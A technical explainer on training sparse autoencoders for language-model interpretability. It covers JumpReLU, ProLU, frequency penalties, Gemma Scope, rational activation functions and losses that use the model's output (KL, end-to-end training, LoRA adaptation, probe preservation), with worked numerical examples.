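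He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, controlled the number of active latents differently for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They used JumpReLU with a penalty tied to a target L0 of 80 or 160. The millions of features are spread over many layers, and no single dictionary has more than about 65,000 latents. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 barely changed the variance explained, averaged over layers, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries weren't reliably better. On attention outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved predictions less consistently across layers than those with 16,000 at the same L0.

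## JumpReLU: a learned threshold and a direct L0 penalty

BatchTopK uses one threshold for the whole dictionary after training. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent and train on L0 itself instead of L1. The activation function leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero otherwise:

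$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

Here $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

In the five-latent example, lowering every bias of a ReLU SAE by 1 removes the false positives but reduces the two correct values from 3.1 and 1.7 to 2.1 and 0.7. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1 removes the same false positives and leaves the correct values unchanged.

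The JumpReLU function takes its name from a 2019 paper by Erichson, Yao and Mahoney on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks, and gated SAEs with shared templates already computed it. JumpReLU SAEs introduced a way to train the thresholds directly, without the gated SAE's auxiliary reconstruction.

### ProLU, a parallel attempt

A few months earlier, Taggart (2024) had proposed nearly the same activation function, ProLU. It uses the encoder bias only to decide whether a latent is active. If $m$ is the dot product of the activation vector with a latent's template and $b$ is the bias, the latent's value is $m$ when both $m$ and $m + b$ are positive, and zero otherwise. A bias of −1 therefore acts as a threshold of 1.

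Taggart's argument against ReLU was that a latent with a nonzero bias can match a feature's strength at only one value. Suppose the bias is −1 and the SAE compensates by making the template 1.5 times longer. The latent then outputs 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2 for a feature of strength 2, which is correct. But it outputs 5 for a strength of 4, and 0.5 for a strength of 1.

The bias in ProLU has no gradient, so Taggart devised two substitutes. One is the gradient the bias would have in a ReLU. The other also depends on the latent's value and changes the template's gradient as well. Taggart found this version by trial and error and derived it afterwards. In tests on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with about 400 million training tokens, ProLU SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions at a given L0 than ReLU SAEs trained with either an L1 or a square-root penalty.

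However, ordinary ReLU SAEs remained on the frontier when Taggart plotted squared error against L1, the two terms in the training loss. Taggart suggested that ProLU might work because its improvised gradients happen to push towards a low L0, rather than because it gets strengths right. OpenAI later found that ProLU SAEs reconstructed less accurately than gated and TopK ones, so Rajamanoharan's group left them out of its comparison.

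### The gradient of the expected loss

The loss for a JumpReLU SAE is the squared error plus a fixed charge $\lambda$ for every active latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

If the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 1.01, the same two latents stay active with the same values, so neither term of the loss changes. The threshold's gradient is therefore zero on this token, as it is on almost any single token. But across millions of tokens, a few pre-activations lie between 1 and 1.01, and raising the threshold switches those latents off, so the average loss changes smoothly with the threshold.

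To see by how much, take one latent with direction $d$ whose pre-activation is exactly at its threshold. Let $e$ be the part of $x$ that the decoder's constant and the other latents leave unexplained. The squared error is $\|e - \theta d\|^2$ with the latent on and $\|e\|^2$ with it off. Since $d$ has length one, switching the latent off raises the error by

$$\|e\|^2 - \|e-\theta d\|^2 = 2\theta\,(d\cdot e) - \theta^2$$

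and saves $\lambda$. The gradient of the expected loss is the average difference between the two, multiplied by how densely pre-activations are packed around the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta\,(d\cdot e) - \theta^2 \;\big|\; z=\theta\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

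Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. On 60% of the tokens where the pre-activation is near 1, the feature is present with strength 1, so $d \cdot e$ is 1 and switching the latent off raises the error by 2 − 1 = 1. On the other 40%, the pre-activation is only interference, so $d \cdot e$ is 0 and switching the latent off lowers the error by 1. The error rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.5 reduction in the L0 penalty, so the threshold should go up. If the density of pre-activations near the threshold is 0.02, the gradient is (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.02 = −0.006. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would switch the latent off on about 0.2% of tokens and lower the expected loss by about 0.0006.

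The threshold doesn't keep rising, because larger pre-activations are more likely to come from real features and removing them adds more error. If 90% of the pre-activations near 1.5 come from real features, switching the latent off there raises the error by 0.9 × 2.25 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.8 on average. This is far more than 0.5, so a threshold of 1.5 is too high. The threshold settles in between, where the average rise in error equals $\lambda$. The density affects the strength of the gradient but not where the threshold settles.

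Without interference, the error would rise by $\theta^2$ and the threshold would settle at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or about 0.71 here. Interference pushes the threshold higher. JumpReLU differs most from an L1 penalty in that a larger $\lambda$ removes more weak features but doesn't directly shrink the ones that remain.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

A batch contains practically no pre-activations exactly equal to the threshold, so nobody can compute the average in the formula directly. Statisticians have a standard solution called kernel density estimation, which uses the values in a small window around the point of interest. For a batch of $N$ tokens and a window of width $\varepsilon$, called the bandwidth, the estimate is

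$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z(x_\alpha)-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I(x) = 2\theta\, d\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

In the simplest version, $K$ is 1 for tokens inside the window and 0 otherwise. $I$ uses the error of the full reconstruction, which includes the latent for tokens just above the threshold but not for those just below. Averaging over both sides gives the expression $2\theta\,(d\cdot e) - \theta^2$ in the exact formula.

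The DeepMind team implemented this with a straight-through estimator, an old method for training through a step function. The SAE uses the real step function to compute its output, but when computing gradients it replaces the step's true derivative with a substitute, $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the window and zero outside. A similar substitute, $-\theta/\varepsilon$, handles the jump in the activation function. The team proved that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the kernel density estimate above, a link to the loss that Taggart's gradients lacked.

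The choice of bandwidth trades noise against bias. With a density of 0.02 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, a window of width 0.01 contains 0.8 tokens on average. Many batches give no gradient, and the rest give a very large one because the formula divides by $\varepsilon$. A window of width 1 contains about 82 tokens, so the estimate is much steadier. But it mixes pre-activations from 0.5 to 1.5, where the share that comes from real features can vary greatly. Rajamanoharan's group scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of one and found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites. Other shapes for $K$, such as a bell curve, gave similar results.

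The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn only to reduce the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers reported that passing invented gradients to the other parameters had worked less well. Replacing the L0 penalty with L1 also gave worse results, which at best roughly matched those of gated SAEs. This suggests that most of JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs comes from the penalty, as one would expect if the two compute the same function.

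A user who wants a particular L0 can replace the penalty with one on the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

Here $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended up close to their target L0 and reconstructed about as well as SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty. This largely removes TopK's advantage in convenience.

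### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. JumpReLU SAEs consistently did less damage to the model's predictions than gated SAEs at the same L0. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better.

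JumpReLU SAEs are also more efficient to train, because they don't run the decoder twice, as gated SAEs do, or find the largest pre-activations on each token, as TopK SAEs do. Few of their latents died, even though the team neither resampled them nor added an auxiliary loss. Gated SAEs trained with their original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20 despite resampling, though a newer version with Anthropic's length-weighted L1 penalty did not need resampling.

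The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", which seems fair. The paper's published comparisons all used one language model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results. In later tests, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU in some settings and worse in others, which doesn't suggest a large gap either.

To check whether the latents were still interpretable, five people rated 405 of them, 135 from each kind of SAE. They judged whether each latent mostly had one meaning, answering yes, maybe or no. The latents came from SAEs at every site and layer, with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. The ratings were distributed similarly for the three methods.

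The team also had Google's Gemini Flash explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations from the explanations. JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher average correlation than gated ones, but the gap was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same kind. An SAE with random weights scored much worse, though still above zero. Gemini predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, without seeing the true values, so the scores don't measure how well the explanations would work on new text.

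### Very frequent latents

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But 80 such latents would add at least 8 to L0, so a researcher looking at individual tokens will often see them.

At higher L0, however, gated SAEs had considerably more latents active on over 1% of tokens than JumpReLU SAEs did. Rajamanoharan's group suggested that gated SAEs might already be close to the best fidelity an SAE can reach without latents that activate very often. If so, removing these latents from a JumpReLU SAE would also remove its advantage in fidelity.

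Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind, tested this. Because an L0 penalty limits only the total activity and not how it is spread across latents, they added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch on which latent $i$ is active, and $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. If $p_0$ is 0.1, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens is penalized only 1% more than under the plain L0 penalty, and one active on 20% of tokens is penalized three times as much. The same straight-through estimator supplies the gradients. This modification doesn't apply to TopK, which has no sparsity penalty.

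The new penalty largely eliminated the very frequent latents at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstructions were slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty but still compared favourably with those from TopK and gated SAEs. JumpReLU's advantage therefore doesn't depend on very frequent latents, at least at this layer.

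Whether the latents became more interpretable depends on how one averages the scores. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE for 1,000-dimensional vectors with 100,000 latents, of which 99,000 each detect a particular pair of words and the other 1,000 do all the reconstruction. Its average interpretability would be excellent, although nearly all of the activity would come from uninterpretable latents. The researchers therefore preferred to weight each latent by how often it is active. By this measure, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than those trained with the plain one, though gated SAEs scored best at low L0. With equal weights there was no clear pattern. The researchers could not explain why the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, while most others became less so.

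A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post on the same experiment, objected that the penalty was ad hoc. If very frequent latents represent something the model uses constantly, forcing the SAE to split them into rarer latents could improve the interpretability scores but make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives some support to this objection. Most of the very frequent latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and were never active together. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE would need such a pair to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. SAEs trained from different random starts had different frequent latents, but these spanned the same subspace. The subspace therefore seems to be a property of the model's activations, even if the individual latents within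 it are arbitrary.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

JumpReLU SAEs became widely available in August 2024, when Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope. The collection has separate SAEs for the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and SAEs for some layers of the 27B model. Most researchers outside industry could not afford to train so many SAEs.

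For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU but switched to a quadratic penalty around a target L0, with targets from 10 to 150, and added a penalty on very frequent latents. An aggressive version of this frequency penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents in the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable by an automated test. Penalizing frequency, earlier an experiment with uncertain benefits, had become a standard part of DeepMind's largest release, although the objection that some dense features are real remained unanswered.

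### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty on each latent's value times the length of its decoder vector. With the recommended settings, the penalty on a latent reaches $\tanh(4) = 0.9993$ of its maximum when this product is 1, so it works much like L0 for all but the weakest activations. The penalty still has a slope for weak activations and can therefore train the encoder and decoder directly.

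Anthropic's team also let the invented gradients reach all the parameters, which DeepMind had found to work less well. They used a much wider window, with a bandwidth of 2 for vectors scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, this would be 2/48, or about 4% of the average length, compared with roughly 0.1% for DeepMind. A wider window gives a steadier but more biased gradient. The two teams may have disagreed about whether the gradients should reach all the parameters because they used different windows and penalties, but neither has published a test of this.

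Anthropic's team set the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents were active on each token at the start of training. They thought this was important for avoiding dead latents, but had not tested most of their choices separately.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* gives reasons to prefer this recipe. In the author's experience, DeepMind's method needed about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect, so the training looked broken. The author had also never got DeepMind's method to work on a toy model.

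This is one person's experience, but DeepMind's settings make it plausible that thresholds move slowly. DeepMind trained the logarithm of each threshold, starting from a threshold of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.00007. The optimiser changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so raising a threshold tenfold takes about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, even if every step goes in the same direction. Noisy gradients would make it slower. DeepMind trained for 8 billion tokens, so slow thresholds mattered less to it than they would to a group training on fewer tokens.

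### Learning the activation function

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all fix the shape of the activation function in advance. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, learn the shape along with everything else. Naiyu Yin and Yue Yu proposed the method in June 2026, and Maosen Tang and Alex Townsend later joined them to work on the theory. Their activation function is a ratio of two polynomials:

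$$r(t) = \frac{a_0 + a_1 t + \dots + a_9 t^9}{1 + |b_1||t| + \dots + |b_8||t|^8}$$

The SAE sets negative outputs to zero. The denominator is always at least 1, so the function stays finite. All latents share the same curve, which adds only 20 parameters to the SAE, including two that scale the curve's input and output.

To make these SAEs, the team copies the weights of an existing SAE, fits the curve to its activation function, and then fine-tunes everything on about 20 million tokens while holding L0 at its original level. One shared curve can't contain thousands of different thresholds, so for a JumpReLU SAE they first rescale each latent. They divide the template by the threshold, adjust the bias to move the threshold to zero, and multiply the decoder direction by the old threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, a pre-activation of 3 becomes 0.5. The latent's value is then 0.5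 + 1 = 1.5, and multiplying by a direction of length 2 gives the original contribution of 3.

### What the theorems prove

The team first proves that the best possible rational SAE reconstructs at least as well as the best ReLU SAE with the same average L0. This follows because every ReLU SAE is also a rational SAE, since setting negative outputs to zero gives exactly ReLU when $r(t) = t$.

The second theorem compares a rational SAE with a given JumpReLU or TopK SAE that has an average of $k$ active latents. It says that some rational SAE with the same decoder and the same average L0 reduces the expected squared error by at least

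$$gk - \varepsilon \;\;\text{(JumpReLU)}, \qquad gk - c\sqrt{k} - \varepsilon \;\;\text{(TopK)}$$

Here $g$ is a positive constant, $c$ is a nonnegative constant, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. The $c\sqrt{k}$ term accounts for what may be lost by switching from exactly $k$ latents per token to a threshold. For TopK, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only when $k$ is large enough.

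This result assumes stability, which mainly requires that latent values stay bounded and that modest changes to them don't change the reconstruction disproportionately. It also assumes that a predictable error remains even after the best overall rescaling of the latent values. For instance, small values across the whole dictionary might still be too high on average and large ones too low, in which case a single curve could correct them all.

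The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If the errors in latent values follow a shared pattern, we would expect a flexible shared curve to be able to reduce them. The theorem makes this precise, but experiments have to determine whether a trained SAE has such a pattern and how large $g$ is. The proof also allows polynomials of any finite degree and doesn't show that training will find the right curve.

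### The measured gains

Fine-tuning could improve an SAE even without a new activation function. The team therefore ran the same procedure with the curve frozen, using SAEs with 4,096 latents for Pythia-160M and an L0 between about 120 and 160. The squared errors, multiplied by 100, were:

| Original activation function | Original SAE | Fine-tuned, curve frozen | Fine-tuned, curve learned |
|---|---|---|---|
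| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU SAE, learning the curve accounts for 93% of the improvement. The curve started as a plain ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU. This is good evidence that the jump is useful, because it emerged in training. For the JumpReLU SAE, the whole procedure reduced the error by only about 2% and left the damage to the model's predictions unchanged.

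Across 51 SAEs for Pythia-160M, the method lowered the squared error for 47 and raised it for one. The reductions were largest at an L0 well above the usual range. For ReLU SAEs, the error fell by 75% on Pythia-160M and 69% on Gemma 2 2B, where the SAEs had L0s of 501 and 1,272, respectively, more than half the number of dimensions in each residual stream. For a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 51, the error fell by 3%. For a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 0.468 to 0.464, less than the typical variation between training runs.

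In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the relative reduction in error grew with L0, but the absolute reduction stayed roughly constant because denser SAEs had less error left to remove. The researchers point out that the gains grow with L0, as their theorem leads one to expect, but the theorem is about the absolute reduction.

The team checked the quality of the latents only in a small way. Classifiers that used all the latents of one SAE were right 93.69% of the time before the upgrade and 93.71% after. This shows the upgrade did not destroy information, but a classifier that uses thousands of latents can be accurate even if few of them mean anything on their own.

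## Losses that use the model's own output

TopK, JumpReLU and the other new activation functions change which latents are active, but SAEs that use them are still trained mainly to reduce squared error, which doesn't measure how much the remaining error affects the rest of the language model. In 2023, Cunningham's team suggested training SAEs on changes in the model's output instead, and several groups have since tried this.

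### The case against squared error

Suppose activation vectors have two dimensions and the next token is always "is" or "are". The later layers use only the second dimension, and the score for "is" exceeds the score for "are" by twice its value. For the vector (6, 1), the model gives "is" a probability of 88%. An SAE that can activate only one latent has to drop one of the dimensions:

| Reconstruction | Squared error | Error divided by squared length | Probability of "is" | KL divergence |
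|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 1 | 0.03 | 50% | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 36 | 0.97 | 88% | 0 |

The KL divergence compares the original probabilities $p$ with the new ones $\hat{p}$ over all possible next tokens $t$:

$$\text{KL}(p, \hat{p}) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{\hat{p}_t}$$

If the original probabilities are correct, this is also the average increase in the model's loss. The first reconstruction has much lower squared error and FVU, although it has lost the only information the model uses.

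Real models are less extreme, but the size of an error still predicts its effect poorly. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to the outputs of MLP layers and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the resulting change in loss. The effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss generally predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and later layers.

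Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2 small's residual stream before layer 10 is much like the first dimension in the example. At every position after the first, they replaced the vector's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. An ordinary SAE nevertheless reproduced the direction faithfully, and several hundred of its latents formed a cluster that pointed partly away from that direction.

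Braun's team acknowledges that this would not matter if a model had few enough features for an SAE to learn them all. But SAEs have a limited number of latents and can keep splitting them into more specific ones, so the training loss determines which features they leave out.

### End-to-end training

Braun and colleagues dropped the reconstruction error entirely. Their end-to-end method splices the SAE's output into the model during training, and the loss compares the resulting predictions with the original ones:

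$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(p, \hat{p}) + \phi\sum_i f_i$$

Here $\phi$ sets the strength of an ordinary L1 penalty. The language model's weights are frozen, so the gradient passes back through the later layers but updates only the SAE. The loss compares $\hat{p}$ with the model's own predictions rather than with the actual next token, so the SAE should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

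An SAE could satisfy this loss by making the later layers reach the right answer in the wrong way. The team therefore tried a second version, which also compares the activation vectors at later layers with the ones the model normally computes there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\|^2$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of $L$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum starts at the next layer, so the SAE can still omit anything at its own layer that doesn't affect later layers.

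The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, about 400 million training tokens and dictionaries that started with 46,080 latents. At layer 6, three SAEs that did similar damage to the model's predictions differed greatly in how many latents they needed:

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
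| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% of the amount the ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAEs larger dictionaries or twice as much data made no noticeable difference.

The end-to-end latents also showed fewer signs of splitting. In the ordinary SAE, different latents responded to "by" in "led by", "stop by" and "step-by-step". The corresponding latents in the SAE that also matched later layers responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. At equal L0, this version's automated interpretability scores were about the same as those of ordinary SAEs. At equal damage to predictions, its scores were higher at two of the three layers tested.

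All these SAEs used ReLU and L1, so some of the improvement might have come from fixing problems that TopK or gated SAEs had already solved. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) later repeated the comparison with TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Training on squared error took 59 hours to reduce the spliced model's loss to 2.60. Training on KL took 37 hours to reach the same loss and eventually reached 2.57, which training on squared error never did. The advantage of KL therefore doesn't depend on using ReLU.

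### A different path to the same predictions

The SAE trained on KL alone was much worse at reconstructing activation vectors, at its own layer and at every later one. Excluding the first position in each text, its reconstructions at layer 6 were on average only 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. A vector that short has a squared error of at least 48% of the original's squared length, even if it points in exactly the right direction. This SAE therefore scores poorly on FVU, although it preserves predictions as well as an ordinary SAE with two and a half times as many active latents.

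The model can still work with short vectors because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. However, the outputs that layers add to the stream don't shrink to match. If a vector of length 10 is reconstructed with length 3.1, a later contribution of length 2 has about three times its usual weight. The model's predictions may still be right, but its computation has changed, which is a serious drawback in a tool for studying that computation.

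Two SAEs trained on KL divergence alone from different random seeds also learned quite different directions, whereas the other two kinds of SAE were fairly consistent between seeds. Many dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same predictions, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

Training the SAE to match activations in later layers as well fixed much of this. Activations in those layers were almost as accurate as with an ordinary SAE, and the reduction in active latents was nearly as large as with KL alone. At the SAE's own layer, the reconstructed vectors were still only 56% as long as the originals. Braun's team thought adding a reconstruction term there might help, but did not try it.

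The same problem arises when researchers replace parts of several layers at once, because one replacement can learn to compensate for another's errors. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss" to train transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The loss penalises any change in the predictions when activations from the model with replacements are fed into the remaining layers of the original model, and vice versa. Each layer's activations then have to work in both models.

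*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a related check that compares three tests. The first replaces a single MLP layer. The second replaces all the MLP layers and gives each replacement the original activations. The third also replaces them all, but gives each replacement activations that contain the errors of earlier replacements. If the replacements exactly reproduced the model's computation, all three tests would give similar results.

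### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

End-to-end training is also slow, taking Braun and colleagues roughly two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training on GPT-2 small. The gap can be much wider on larger models, because every step requires two forward passes through the language model and one backward pass. Ordinary training needs only one forward pass to collect each activation vector, and that pass can stop at the SAE's layer. It can also reuse the vectors for many SAEs and shuffle them so that each batch contains unrelated tokens.

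Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, these differences together could multiply the compute needed to run the language model by up to 48. The extra passes contribute a factor of 4, running the whole model a factor of 2, and not sharing activation vectors a factor of 6.

Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and use the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

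$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p,\hat{p})\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}}$$

The two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. Recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch makes them equal, so the total loss stays on its original scale and any sparsity penalty keeps roughly the same relative strength. $\alpha$ has to be held constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the KL would cancel out, leaving only the squared error.

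This short fine-tune closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the spliced model and the original. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents and took about half as long. At 20 active latents it did worse and was still improving when training ended. Karvonen's version of end-to-end training includes squared error at the SAE's own layer, which neither of Braun's losses does, so the result doesn't directly show that the fine-tune is better than Braun's method.

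Fine-tuning on KL alone preserved the model's predictions no better than the mixed loss did, and it made the squared error much worse. Keeping the squared error in the loss therefore doesn't seem to make the predictions any worse, and it prevents the SAE from moving towards the very short reconstructions that pure end-to-end training produces.

Much of the damage to predictions also seems to have a simple cause. When Karvonen restricted the fine-tune to a very simple, rank-2 change to the SAE's weight matrices, it gave more than half the benefit. A small correction to the SAE's output gave about 60% of the benefit, but adding one after the full fine-tune helped very little, so the methods seem to fix the same error. Even the full fine-tune left at least half of the original gap.

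The effect on the latents is less clear. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning raised some SAEBench scores and lowered others, and for TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests than fine-tuned SAEs that preserved the model's predictions equally well. Karvonen suggests that training on unshuffled text may be responsible, or that the tests give higher scores to latents that are easy to name than to those the model uses.

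*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the fine-tune can also improve transcoders. McDougall and colleagues applied it to a small selection of their SAEs for Gemma Scope 2, adding a setting for the weight of the KL term.

Olmo and colleagues use the model's output in yet another way. They keep squared error as the loss but change how a TopK SAE chooses its latents. The SAE ranks each latent by

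$$z_i\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}|\big)$$

where the gradient term estimates how strongly the latent's direction affects the model's loss. A weak latent can therefore displace a stronger one that has less effect. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed about as well as TopK SAEs and did slightly less damage to predictions. But the model's loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so the gradient may give the SAE some information about the right answer. It also requires a backward pass through the model whenever someone wants to know which latents are active.

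### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues left the SAE alone and changed the language model around it. They inserted a trained SAE, froze it, and trained small additions to the model's weights so that its predictions would match those of the original model without the SAE. The additions use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

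$$W + AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 2,304 rows and columns, it has 5.3 million entries. With a rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ have only about 295,000 between them.

After training on 15 million tokens, the adapted Gemma 2 models closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Chen's team adapted only the layers after these SAEs, because changing earlier layers could have made more latents active. The activation vectors and their reconstructions therefore did not change, so the FVU and every other measure of reconstruction at the SAE's layer stayed the same even though the loss gap shrank.

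For a new TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training followed by adaptation reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation was faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. Karvonen later found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

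Adaptation seems most useful when researchers insert several SAEs at once to trace a computation across layers. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, compounding errors raised the loss to 7.83, and adapting the model reduced it to 2.78.

One objection to adaptation is that the model being explained is no longer the original. Chen and colleagues concede that this may be unacceptable for some uses, but argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model and that adaptation brings its predictions closer to the original's. They also checked whether the adapted layers reached those predictions through different computations, as end-to-end SAEs can. They found that the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with adaptation than without it.

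Adapting the layers after the SAE works well for someone who needs a working model with an SAE inside it. It is less convincing as a way to learn how the original model works, because the adapted weights may compute similar activations differently. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers, so that layer may largely be learning to correct the SAE's errors. A circuit traced through it would include the correction, which the original model doesn't contain. Adapting later layers makes no difference to a researcher who only wants to know which latents are active at the SAE's layer.

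### Preserving linear readouts

Researchers often use activation vectors to train linear probes, which predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) asks whether a probe retrained on the reconstructions would make the same predictions as one trained on the original vectors. "Decoder" in the title means the probe, not the SAE's own decoder.

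The probes use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the rows of $X$ are the activation vectors for $n$ tokens and $y$ lists the property's value on each token, the best probe's predictions are

$$P\,y, \qquad P = G\,(G + n\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad G = XX^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $G$ holds the dot products between all pairs of activation vectors. If $\hat{P}$ is the same matrix computed from the reconstructions, the distortion for that property is $\|Py - \hat{P}y\|^2$.

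Two SAEs can have the same squared error and L0 but distort different properties. Suppose the activation vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second perfectly, while another reconstructs the first perfectly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. A probe with $\lambda = 0.5$ is trained to predict a property that is 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second. It predicts 0.5 for the first vector when trained on the original vectors or the second SAE's reconstructions, but 0.69 when trained on the first SAE's reconstructions. If the property is present only in the second vector, only the second SAE changes the probe's prediction for that vector.

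Deshpande trained SAEs on squared error plus the average distortion over random targets. The average distortion gives less weight to a direction's strength than squared error does. If two perpendicular directions have total squared strengths of 36 and 1 in a batch, and $n\lambda = 1$, leaving out the stronger one adds 36 times as much squared error as leaving out the weaker one, but less than 4 times as much average distortion. The stronger direction still matters more in this simplified case. The KL divergence in the first example reversed the order, but the average distortion can do so only if the researcher gives some properties extra weight.

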